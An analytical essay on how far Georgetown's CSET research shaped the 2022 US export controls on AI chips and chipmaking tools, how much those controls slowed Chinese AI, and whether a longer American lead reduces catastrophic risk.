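| Matheny, January 2019 | Controls likely to be effective | Controls likely to be counter-productive |
| Flynn, February 2020 | High priority | Only narrow limits until tools are under control |
| Khan and Flynn, April 2020 | Refuse licences for lithography at 45 nanometres and below | Keep selling for peaceful commercial use |
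| NSCAI, March 2021 | Presumption of denial for advanced lithography | Certificates and quarterly sales reports |
| The rule of October 2022 | Licence, mostly with presumption of denial | Licence, mostly with presumption of denial |

### From Georgetown to the White House

The fullest account of what happened next is in The Wire China, whose reporters spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials. By 2021 Matheny, Buchanan, Saif Khan and Tarun Chhabra had left CSET for the Biden administration, where they were joined by Chris McGuire, who had led research at the NSCAI. They worked in the National Security Council and the White House science office, and had instructions from the transition onwards to prepare controls on chipmaking tools. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, backed them. The plan then grew to include AI chips, even foreign-made ones, under the foreign direct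 product rule. Several former officials describe Chhabra as a key architect, who won the cooperation of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. President Biden had approved the controls by early 2022.

Buchanan tells a similar story in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* (2026) and explains why the group felt so strongly. In 2020 Dario Amodei and colleagues published "scaling laws", formulas that relate a model's performance to the computing power behind it. OpenAI's GPT-3 followed in May and seemed to confirm them. Buchanan says this convinced him and others who were about to enter government, though in 2021 they couldn't prove it to anyone else. Senior officials were busy with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine, and Sullivan "gave us a lot of rope". In one meeting, a colleague told Buchanan that he had worked out the theory but this was practice. Buchanan says the theory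 was the easy part, since several of them had written it down in 2019 and 2020.

All this suggests that the research caused much of the policy. A few people with an unusual belief about compute reached the White House together, and they finished the rule the month before ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that CSET and the NSCAI were the two most influential institutions outside government on the question.

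The money also paid for work that other think tanks would have struggled to afford. Dewey Murdick, then CSET's director, told Jordan Schneider in *CSET* that the centre gave Khan, a former patent attorney, "multiple years" to study subjects such as lithography and find the points at which China's progress could be slowed. Schneider guessed that some of the centre's reports cost more than $750,000, compared with the usual $100,000 to $200,000. According to Murdick, Open Philanthropy funded the work but had no editorial control and did not review whom CSET hired.

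These accounts come largely from people who took part in the work or admired it, who have reasons to remember it as decisive. The instruction to start on tools also suggests that the research was less decisive than they remember. It came during the transition, before the group had settled into its new jobs, so the incoming leadership probably wanted such controls already.

### What Washington was already doing

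American officials were already limiting China's access to chip technology before CSET existed. Khan and Flynn acknowledge that the lithography machines in their plan already needed licences from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, which usually granted them. The NSCAI proposed keeping China two generations behind, which would have formalised what *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, in The Financial Express, calls a longstanding regulatory practice.

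In 2018 the US government imposed export controls on Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker that was installing equipment in a new $6 billion factory. American and Dutch suppliers withdrew their support staff at once, and the company stopped production. Anyone in Washington who followed the news could have learned from this that Chinese factories depended on foreign toolmakers. Khan and Flynn cite the case as a precedent for their plan.

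The Trump administration next targeted Huawei, which it added to the Entity List in 2019. Its aim, Bown (2021) writes in *The Missing Chips*, was "to starve Huawei of inputs, especially semiconductors". Bown calls the approach clumsy because many of the chips that American companies design are made abroad. Suppliers argued that goods never shipped from the United States were not American exports. In 2020 the administration closed this gap with the foreign direct product rule, which let it forbid TSMC in Taiwan from selling to Huawei. It also put SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, on the Entity List.

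The campaign also covered chipmaking tools. US officials pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from shipping an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, and the Dutch decided not to renew the export licence. Khan and Flynn called this a "commendable start to our suggested approach", so the US government had acted on the most important machine before their paper came out. Ball (2025), testifying to a House committee, described chipmaking equipment as the issue that President Trump had identified in 2019, and CNAS (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, dates the first tool controls on China to the same year. Matheny's letter of January 2019 may have had some influence, but the timing alone is weak evidence.

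McGuire had good reason to stress the research, but he also credited the previous administration. He told The Wire China that his side had found a weak point in the supply chain and that "the Trump administration demonstrated we had the regulatory tools".

Other organisations were giving the same advice. The NSCAI had recommended tool controls by January 2020, according to a law-firm note by Abdelhady, and CNAS's *Countering China's Technonationalism* (2020) called for a new approach to high-end technology exports in the same month as Khan and Flynn's paper. CSIS's *AI Export Controls for National Security* names all three organisations as supporters of tool controls. They weren't fully independent, since Matheny belonged to two of them. Not every expert agreed. CSIS's *Managing Semiconductor Exports to China* warned that overly broad restrictions would hurt the United States more than China.

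The Trump administration's chip measures applied to named companies rather than cutting off AI chips to a whole country, and an official who wanted to go further could have named more companies. The 2022 rule instead set a performance threshold and applied it to every buyer in China. Doug O'Laughlin, an analyst at the consultancy SemiAnalysis, told The Wire China that one of the biggest surprises was that American companies would not be selling AI chips to China at all. If industry specialists did not expect the ban, it probably wasn't the next step that any administration would have taken.

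Events in 2022 explain the timing of the controls better than the decision to impose them. Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. Talks with Japan and the Netherlands were going slowly. Then Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan on 2 August, and China responded by firing missiles into the waters around the island. A former official said the crisis created an "enabling environment" and made steps already well under way more urgent. Later that month the government told Nvidia it would need licences for its two best chips. But Biden had approved the controls months earlier, so the crisis can't have produced them. The H100 is also poor evidence against the research's influence, since its launch would have alarmed only people who already thought compute was decisive.

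### A chip ban that the papers advised against

The Wire China describes the CSET reports as calls to control both chips and chipmaking tools. But for chips, the reports recommended only narrow limits on military and surveillance users, and they opposed broader limits until controls on tools had worked.

The 2022 rule restricted tools on the same day as chips, but Flynn had asked for tool controls first, and Khan and Flynn wanted proof that those controls were limiting China's factories. The Netherlands and Japan did not agree to join until January 2023, and they then adopted weaker controls than Washington wanted. In the ChinaTalk interview, Schneider said that exports of chipmaking equipment to China had doubled after the controls began, and Buchanan said that a more aggressive option would have been to ban foreign tools outright with the foreign direct product rule. In November 2025 Ball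 told Congress that the tool controls still had large gaps. By the reasoning of the 2020 papers, the chip ban came too early and would push China to replace its imports. CSET made this objection before the critics of the controls did.

The authors had fair reasons to change their minds. Flynn's paper came out three months before GPT-3, and evidence for the importance of compute grew quickly after that. Waiting for the allies would have given Chinese companies time to stock up on H100s. Selling chips may not have kept China dependent, because Xi Jinping had explicitly set out to reduce its reliance on high-tech imports, according to Pottinger (2023) in *Silicon Triangle*. But the authors acted on these reasons as officials, and following the advice in the 2020 papers could not have led to a general ban on AI chips.

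Counting the authors' work in office as an effect of the research can reverse the research's value. Suppose, for illustration, that the tool controls lowered the risk of catastrophe by 4 basis points and the chip controls raised it by 6. If only the written advice counts, the research might be responsible for 20 per cent of the tool controls and none of the chip controls, so it lowered the risk by 0.8 basis points. If the work in office also counts, and adds 30 per cent of the chip controls, the research raised the risk by 1 basis point (0.8 minus 1.8). If the tool controls had raised the risk and the chip controls had lowered it by the same amounts, counting the work in office would change the grant's estimated effect from harmful to beneficial.

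### Whether the authors' work in office counts

It would be strange to credit or blame a paper for a decision that contradicts it. But CSET's funding also paid for people, and CSET had always meant to prepare its staff for important policy jobs. A funder that wants to know what its money changed has to include what those people did in those jobs, whether or not it likes the results. It can't claim the rule as a success of CSET's alumni and then disown any damage because the papers had recommended something else.

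However, CSET was not responsible for everything its former staff did. Matheny had already run the intelligence community's research agency and could have reached the White House from there. Buchanan had been studying AI since about 2015, and he attributes his conviction about compute to the scaling laws, which came from researchers at an AI company. McGuire came from a commission that Congress had created, so part of his work can be credited to the grants only if CSET shaped the commission's views. CSET's influence is clearest in Khan's case. CSET turned him from a patent attorney into a specialist on chip supply chains, and without it he would probably not have been working on them in the White House.

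Biden approved the rule and Sullivan defended it, with intelligence that no think tank had. They are morally responsible for it even if a grant made it more likely, and the share of the policy that the research caused does not measure anyone's guilt.

### Three ways to assign the share

One way to estimate the research's influence is to imagine that none of it existed, with no CSET, no commission, and no analysts anywhere who had studied which countries make which machines. Officials could hardly have written the 2022 rule in that case, so research gets nearly all of the credit or blame. This estimate is far too high for the grants, because the NSCAI would still have existed and the Fujian Jinhua episode would still have happened if Open Philanthropy had refused to fund CSET.

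A more realistic comparison is with a world without the small White House group and its ideas, where the same policy might have come later or in a narrower form. ChatGPT's release date allows a rough estimate of the delay. The group took about 21 months, from Biden's inauguration to October 2022, to turn a conviction into a rule. If other officials had started when ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022 and worked at the same speed, their rule would have arrived in August 2024, 22 months late. If the controls' effect is spread evenly over the eight years to October 2030, that delay would lose 23 per cent of it.

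A later rule might also have been permanently weaker, because Nvidia would have had more money and more warning. When officials revised the limits in 2023, the Commerce Department proposed letting the company sell China a chip roughly equal to one the revision was meant to stop. The White House and the other three departments refused. That suggests Commerce alone would have written a weaker rule, but also that the group in the White House had allies.

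The table gives rough probabilities for what would have happened without the group. The same rule on tools is more likely to have been adopted on time, because the Trump administration and the NSCAI had already moved so far toward it.

| Without the group | Effect lost | Probability for chips | Probability for tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much the same rule at about the same time | 0% | 20% | 40% |
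| The same rule 22 months later | 23% | 50% | 50% |
| A lasting rule with half the effect | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Expected loss | | 27% | 17% |

The probabilities are judgements, and the estimate also depends on the length of the period counted. If only the first five years count, because dangerous AI arrives early, a 22-month delay loses 37 per cent of the effect. But chips that China bought in 2023 would be outdated by 2028, so the first months of a ban may matter less than the later ones.

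The last method is the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. It imagines the parties joining one at a time, notes how much each adds on joining, and averages this over every possible order. Take three parties: the research (including the people who carried it into office), the legal precedents from the Trump years, and a White House that wanted to act. Suppose that without the White House nothing happens, and that the other combinations produce these shares of the rule's actual effect:

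| Parties present | Share of the effect |
|---|---|
| White House alone | 10% |
| White House and research | 30% |
| White House and precedents | 75% |
| All three | 100% |

The three factors can be added in six orders. In the three orders where the research comes before the White House, it adds nothing. In the one order where it comes after the White House but before the precedents, it adds 20 points, from 10 to 30. In the two orders where it comes last, it adds 25 points, from 75 to 100. The average across all six orders is 70 divided by 6, so the research's share is about 12 per cent. The same procedure gives the precedents 34 per cent and the White House 54 per cent.

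Removing each party in turn gives different numbers. Without the research, 25 per cent of the effect is lost; without the precedents, 70 per cent; and without the White House, all of it. These losses add up to 195 per cent, so if three supporters each claimed what would have been lost without them, together they would claim almost twice the policy's effect. Shapley values always add up to 100 per cent, which makes them a fair way to divide credit.

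Shapley values are a poor guide to whether a grant was worth making. In this example, a funder that refused to pay would have removed 25 per cent of the policy's effect, not 12. The Shapley value also depends on how one counts the parties. If the research and the government are both indispensable, each gets half. If the government is instead counted as four indispensable departments, the research gets a fifth, even though the facts are the same.

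The Shapley value is more useful where two parties duplicate each other. If either CSET's papers or the NSCAI's report would have been enough on its own to win the argument for tool controls, removing just one changes nothing, so each appears worthless. The Shapley value instead credits each with half of what they achieved together. A low share for CSET is therefore compatible with a high share for research as a whole. But a funder deciding whether to spend $100 million needs to know what would have changed if it had refused, so the right measure of the causal share is what would have been lost without the research.

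### A range, and the records that would narrow it

The expected losses of 27 per cent for chips and 17 per cent for tools reflect the influence of the whole White House group. Only part of that influence is due to the grants, because some members would have been in government anyway, with similar views. Buchanan lists five people who arrived in 2021: Chhabra, McGuire, Khan, Teddy Collins and himself. Three of them came from CSET, and Khan probably owed it the most. If the grants account for half of the group's influence, their share is about 13 per cent of the chip controls and 8 per cent of the tool controls.

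The share for chips falls to about 3 per cent if there was a 70 per cent chance of the same rule on time, a 25 per cent chance of delay and a 5 per cent chance of a weaker rule, and the grants account for a third of the group's influence. It rises to about 29 per cent if there was no chance of the same rule on time, delay and a weaker rule were equally likely, and the grants account for four fifths of the group's influence. For tools, the share ranges from about 2 to 20 per cent. The low end assumes a 75 per cent chance of the same rule on time and a 25 per cent chance of delay, while the high end uses the table's probabilities for chips. The grants again account for a third of the group's influence at the low end and four fifths at the high end.

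The grants may have caused more of the chip ban, which CSET's papers opposed, than of the tool controls, which they recommended. Officials were already restricting tools, and several organisations were urging them to do more, whereas the general ban on AI chips seems to have depended much more on a few people in the White House. If one counts only what the papers recommended, the share caused by the grants is about zero for the chip controls and perhaps 5 per cent at most for the tool controls.

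Government files could narrow these ranges considerably. The most valuable find would be a plan from the last months of the first Trump administration to cut off all of China from AI chips. It would push the share for chips towards the bottom of its range, while a thorough search that found no such plan would push it up. Papers from the Biden transition would show who ordered the work on tools and whether that person had read CSET's reports. Dated drafts of the rule would show who added chips to the plan and when. Minutes of interdepartmental meetings would show what Commerce or Defense would have accepted without White House pressure. CSET's own correspondence could show how much the NSCAI's staff took from its researchers, and whether Chhabra and Buchanan had other routes into government.

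The public can request some of these files under the Presidential Records Act, which allows requests for a president's papers five years after a term ends. That date was January 2026 for Trump's first term and is January 2030 for Biden's. Papers on national security can stay closed for longer, and those are the most likely to show how much of the policy the research caused.

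## How far the controls slowed Chinese AI

By the end of 2025 China had a little under a tenth of the world's AI compute, but since 2023 its best models have been only about seven months behind the best American ones on average. Supporters of the controls tend to quote the share of compute, and critics tend to quote the lag. Neither figure measures the effect of the controls, because China would probably have been behind without them.

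### China's share of the world's compute

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. Most of the estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's leading AI chips, by computing power, at the end of 2025, while Google alone owned about 25 per cent. China's share had been falling.

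That figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the same date, about a third of all the compute in China. Adding the roughly 1.2 million that China had bought legally or made itself gives about 1.9 million, or 8 to 9 per cent of the world total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a later estimate, based on customs records, that about 10 per cent of AI compute since 2022 ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

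These totals cover chips inside China, but Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes Western cloud services in its estimates. One analyst counted chips and reached 2.7 million H100-equivalents, while a colleague estimated how much compute China's AI services need and reached 2.8 million. They did not compare numbers beforehand, but the colleague admits to much guesswork and says both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to offset each other.

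The size of a single site also matters for training one large model. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has computing capacity equivalent to about 81,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Huawei, SMIC and the shortage of memory

China is struggling to make its own AI chips, as would be expected if the controls on chipmaking tools worked. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. Because Huawei's chips are much weaker, they would provide less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia's (880,000 H100-equivalents compared with 23 million). Huawei's newest chip does about half as much arithmetic per second as the H100, which Nvidia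 began shipping in 2022.

SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep that advantage until 2030, because SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. In 2026, though, the tightest limit is the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Huawei has been using up a stock of Samsung memory from 2024, and it seems to have designed one version of its newest chip around slower memory that a Chinese company can make in quantity. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

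Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says he leads more than 2,000 companies that aim to make China over 70 per cent self-sufficient across the chip industry by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. But Huawei's past output overstates what China could make alone. A shell company illegally obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC for Huawei, and a teardown of its leading 2025 chip found TSMC processors and Korean memory. In mid-2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI's estimate is 800,000, and the foreign parts probably explain much of the difference.

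This is the best evidence that any of the controls worked, but it does not isolate the effect of the October 2022 rule, because the block on extreme ultraviolet machines came before it and the limits on memory came after. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues that without that block, SMIC would have bought many of the machines after its first one and would probably have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. If so, most of that lost output would be due to the earlier block, not the 2022 rule.

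### How far Chinese models are behind

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by between 4 and 14 months, with an average of 7.

Some comparisons make the gap look smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the top American and Chinese models only 2.7 per cent apart. How many months that gap represents depends on how fast scores are rising. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced a very large model called Kimi K3. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on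 12, though a developer can choose which tests to publish.

Epoch AI also finds that since January 2026 the best models with published weights have been four months behind the best closed ones. This figure doesn't measure the gap between China and the United States, but many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so critics of the controls can cite it as a sign that China is catching up.

US government testers found a clearer gap on practical work. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that the best American model it tested solved over 20 per cent more software engineering and cyber security tasks than DeepSeek's best. The center tested only one Chinese developer's models, which have since improved, and it belongs to the department that runs the export controls.

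A short lag could also have causes unrelated to chips. Chinese developers can train their models on the answers of American models, which is called distillation. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* mentions that all three American companies have complained about it. If distillation closes part of the gap, the controls may have slowed China's own research by more than seven months, and the tests would not show it. Less money or fewer experienced researchers could also explain a long lag.

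### How Nvidia chips still reached Chinese developers

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1, the models that made it famous, on Nvidia's H800 (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*). The H800 was a version of the H100 redesigned for China, with slower data exchange, and the controls allowed it until October 2023. DeepSeek's success did the most to discredit the controls, but it shows that the first threshold was badly drawn and is much weaker evidence about whether a stricter ban could work. It also means that the chip controls hardly constrained Chinese developers before late 2023, so any effect on their models would have appeared about a year later than one would expect counting from October 2022.

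Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth of H20 chips, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the April 2025 ban. When Washington lifted the ban, Beijing restricted imports of the H20, so part of China's chip shortage since then has been its own government's choice.

The H200 decision narrowed the gap between what Nvidia makes and what it may sell to China. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculate that the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips fell from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. These figures compare single chips, so China gains compute only if it receives enough of them, which is unlikely while Nvidia's halt to shipments lasts.

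Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI estimates it in two ways. One starts from known cases of diverted chips, allows for undetected ones, and gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The other starts from the number of dealers in China and how much each sells, and gives about 700,000. The two results are fairly close, but the combined estimate has a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling comes to light, and Epoch AI assumes anything from 10 to 80 per cent.

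Two cases account for almost nine tenths of the compute in the list of diversion cases. US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and Bloomberg found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, seemed to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Most of the allegations have not been proven in court. Trade records also suggest diversion, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

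Documented purchases of restricted chips are often tiny compared with estimates of total smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, for $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024, or 10 per cent of China's training compute, with a possible range of 1 to 40 per cent. If the higher estimates are right, the controls held back far less compute than the legal sales figures imply.

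Chinese companies could also get around the controls legally by renting chips abroad. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at CSET, told TechCrunch that it made no sense to keep chips out of mainland China and then let Chinese companies use them in Malaysia (Fernholz, *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*). The amount they rented is almost entirely unknown. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The low figure would add about a third to the compute inside China, while the high one would mean that Chinese companies rented nearly half of the world's AI compute, which is hard to believe.

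### Fingerprints of Blackwell chips

In November 2026 Unemployment Labs, an independent group led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published the best technical evidence so far that Chinese developers use Nvidia's newest chips. The group examined published model weights and matched six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group to Blackwell chips.

Before training starts, a program fills the model's weights with random-looking numbers generated from a single starting number. Their arrangement depends partly on how many processing units the chip has. Training leaves a few weights almost unchanged, so a researcher can identify the type of chip by trying different starting numbers and chip types until one combination reproduces those weights. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese report on the analysis, a Blackwell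 chip reproduced 461 of the 469 rows of weights that DePue selected from one DeepSeek model, and an H100 could not reproduce them. Barik writes in *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips* that the method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it.

The match identifies the chip that set up the weights, but a developer could then have trained the model on other chips. Unemployment Labs states that its findings "do not establish where the chips were located", as The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* reports. The chips may have been in a rented data centre abroad, which was legal. In February 2026, however, an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips that were probably in Inner Mongolia. By mid-November no outside group had fully repeated the physical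 tests.

The group estimates, with little confidence, that training the models took about 12,000 Blackwell chips (range 7,000 to 22,000). At about 2.5 H100s per Blackwell chip, that equals about 30,000 H100s, less than 2 per cent of the compute inside China. A leak that is small relative to the world's supply can therefore be enough to train a leading model.

Not every Chinese developer had Blackwell chips. The latest models from Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and others still showed signs of using the previous generation of chips. Meituan, a delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China asks in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* whether this is technically plausible. If the claim is true, a developer can train a very large model without Nvidia chips, though a very large model isn't necessarily a good one.

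### The view that the controls changed little

Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary who oversaw the October 2022 rule, told The Wall Street Journal in December 2024 that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand". She thought American investment in research and factories mattered more, though she wasn't calling for an end to the controls.

Chatham House gives three reasons to expect little from controls on hardware. Demand for AI makes smuggling so profitable that enforcement can't keep up, better methods increasingly replace raw computing power, and countries gain as much from spreading AI through the economy as from having the best model. Smaller models are enough for many uses. Chatham House also cites Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a 2023 phone with an advanced SMIC chip that American officials had not expected. The phone shows only that SMIC could make such a chip, and Huawei's AI chip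 output three years later shows how hard it is to make advanced chips in large numbers.

AI Frontiers concluded in July 2025 that the tool controls had severely held back Chinese chipmaking, but that the chip controls had "not seriously slowed" improvements in the quality of Chinese models. It said the difference in chips might begin to matter over the following year or two. Epoch AI's average of seven months, which covers part of that period, gives no clear sign that it has.

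People on both sides also draw lessons from CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted sales of technology to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. The Soviet Union got around the controls by copying IBM's computers and, in the early 1980s, buying equipment for making quieter submarine propellers from Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway. Soviet computing still fell further behind, which suggests that an embargo can slow a country even when some technology gets through. Copying may have widened the gap, since a country can only copy machines that others have already built.

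The CoCom precedent is weak evidence about China. The Soviet economy was bad at turning inventions into products, so its computers might have fallen behind even without the embargo. China has large private technology companies that compete with each other and sell worldwide. CoCom also brought the main suppliers together, whereas the United States acted alone in October 2022.

### Chinese companies on the shortage of chips

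Supporters of the controls answer that Chinese developers complain about a shortage of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that "bans on shipments of advanced chips" were the problem and that money never had been. In early 2025 Wang Qi, a senior executive at Tencent's cloud business, suggested that the shortage could slow the adoption of AI or make it more expensive. DeepSeek restricted access to its service that year, presumably because it didn't have enough chips to meet demand.

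After the H200 decision of December 2025, Chris McGuire argued in *China's AI Chip Deficit* for keeping the controls, which he had helped write in the Biden White House. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei still can't match Nvidia on AI chips, says CFR report* describes his findings and adds that several Chinese cloud companies have called a lack of hardware their biggest constraint in running large models.

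Chinese AI companies have reasons to exaggerate their chip shortages, because blaming American policy gives them an excuse for falling behind and a case for state support. American developers also complain that they have too few chips, though no government limits their access. But Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, made his complaint before the company became famous, and its published work on saving memory and computing time is what one would expect from a developer short of chips.

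Most of these complaints concern running models for customers rather than training them, which fits the other evidence. A few tens of thousands of chips are enough to train a good model, but serving hundreds of millions of users takes far more. The controls may therefore have limited how widely China uses AI more than how good its best models are. However, media reports from around 2025 suggested that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips may have been idle, which would count against this explanation. AI Frontiers attributes some of this to badly run data centres owned by state companies, and suggests the controls may have encouraged such companies to buy chips for political reasons.

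### The missing comparison

Measuring the effect of the controls would require knowing how Chinese AI would have developed without them. Comparing China before and after October 2022 doesn't help much, because ChatGPT appeared the following month and changed AI spending everywhere. Comparing China with the United States doesn't help either, because the two countries differ in much more than access to chips.

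According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. With less revenue, Chinese developers would have bought fewer chips than American ones even if Nvidia had been free to sell to them. But Chinese companies were willing to pay smugglers' prices and the state was willing to subsidise purchases, so they would clearly have bought more chips without the controls.

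The controls may also have helped American developers directly. When Nvidia is selling all the chips it can get TSMC to make, a chip that isn't sold to China goes to another buyer, usually an American company. Part of the American lead would then come from faster progress in the United States, and an estimate of how much the controls slowed China would not include that part.

Jin and colleagues come closest to a proper comparison. They counted how often programmers copied open language-model projects to work on them. Around major American policy announcements, the average rose by 0.143 copies per project per week for projects linked to China and by 0.012 for those linked to the United States. The American figures serve as a rough control group because both countries saw the same advances in AI at the same time. After 2022, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save compute. But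 the study measures where programmers put their effort, not how good their models became, and Jin and colleagues claim only an association with the controls.

### Estimating the delay in months

One can still estimate the delay by asking how long it takes ordinary progress to make up for a shortage of chips. Suppose China would have had *k* times as much compute without the controls, that the compute behind leading models grows by a factor *g* each year, and that better methods make each unit of compute *e* times more useful each year. If Chinese developers progress at the same rates from a lower level, then

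delay in years = log *k* ÷ log (*g* × *e*)

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. Estimates of yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency vary, but a factor of 3 is reasonable for language models. Together, these gains multiply a leading developer's effective compute by 12.3 each year.

The value of *k* depends on how much compute China would have had without the controls, which can't be observed. Nvidia said in 2023 that China and the other countries under the controls had recently provided 20 to 25 per cent of its data centre revenue. If China would have kept 25 per cent of the world's compute and in fact has about 10 per cent, *k* is 2.5. The delay is then log 2.5 divided by log 12.3, or 0.37 years, a little over four months.

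| Assumption | *k* | *g* | *e* | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shortage barely affects leading developers | 1.2 | 4.1 | 3 | 1 month |
| Main example | 2.5 | 4.1 | 3 | 4 months |
| Compute grows more slowly | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 5 months |
| Slower growth and twice the shortage | 5 | 2.5 | 3 | 10 months |
| China has 1 per cent of world compute | 25 | 4.1 | 3 | 15 months |

The low case is plausible because training a leading Chinese model seems to take so little of China's compute that a developer with first access to the best chips might lose almost no time. A shortage takes longer to make up when compute grows more slowly, and growth may now be slowing. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. A *k* of 5 would be right if China's useful compute were closer to the 5 per cent estimate, which excludes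 smuggled chips.

The last row describes controls much tighter than the real ones, under which China would depend on chips with Chinese memory. A delay of 15 months is within the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic thinks possible. If the formula is roughly right, smuggling, renting and licensed sales prevented most of the delay that the controls could have caused.

The formula could be wrong in either direction because it assumes that Chinese developers learn new methods as quickly as anyone else. The delay is longer than the formula estimates if they need large numbers of chips to discover methods that American companies keep secret, and shorter, possibly zero, if the shortage leads them to find better methods than they otherwise would have. The measured lag, which averages seven months, gives a rough check. A delay of four months would account for a little over half of it. A delay of ten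 months would mean that without the controls Chinese models would have been ahead by three months on average, which is hard to reconcile with how little their developers earn.

A reasonable range for the delay to China's best models by 2026 is zero to ten months, with a best guess of about four. The controls probably caused almost no delay to models released in 2023 and 2024, because Chinese developers could still use H800 chips.

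The controls have a larger effect on how much AI China can run. With *k* at 2.5, China can run only 40 per cent as many copies of a given model as it could have without the controls, however efficient the model is. That gap lasts as long as the chip shortage does, even if the best Chinese model is as good as the best American one.

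## Whether a longer American lead makes AI safer

Epoch AI found that China's best models were seven months behind the American ones. If the controls account for about four of those months, the gap would have been roughly three months without them. The longer lead reduces the risk of catastrophe only if American developers are more careful when their rival is seven months behind than they would be if it were three months behind. Game theorists have worked out when a developer would be more careful, and the events of 2026 provide some evidence of whether real developers and governments behave that way.

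### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. It then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

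A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Disaster becomes more likely with more enmity and, usually, with more teams. If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, the chance of disaster with *n* teams is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if that is negative. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, the chance is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Keeping one of the five out of the race would cut it to 75 per cent, which supports the argument for having fewer developers at the frontier.

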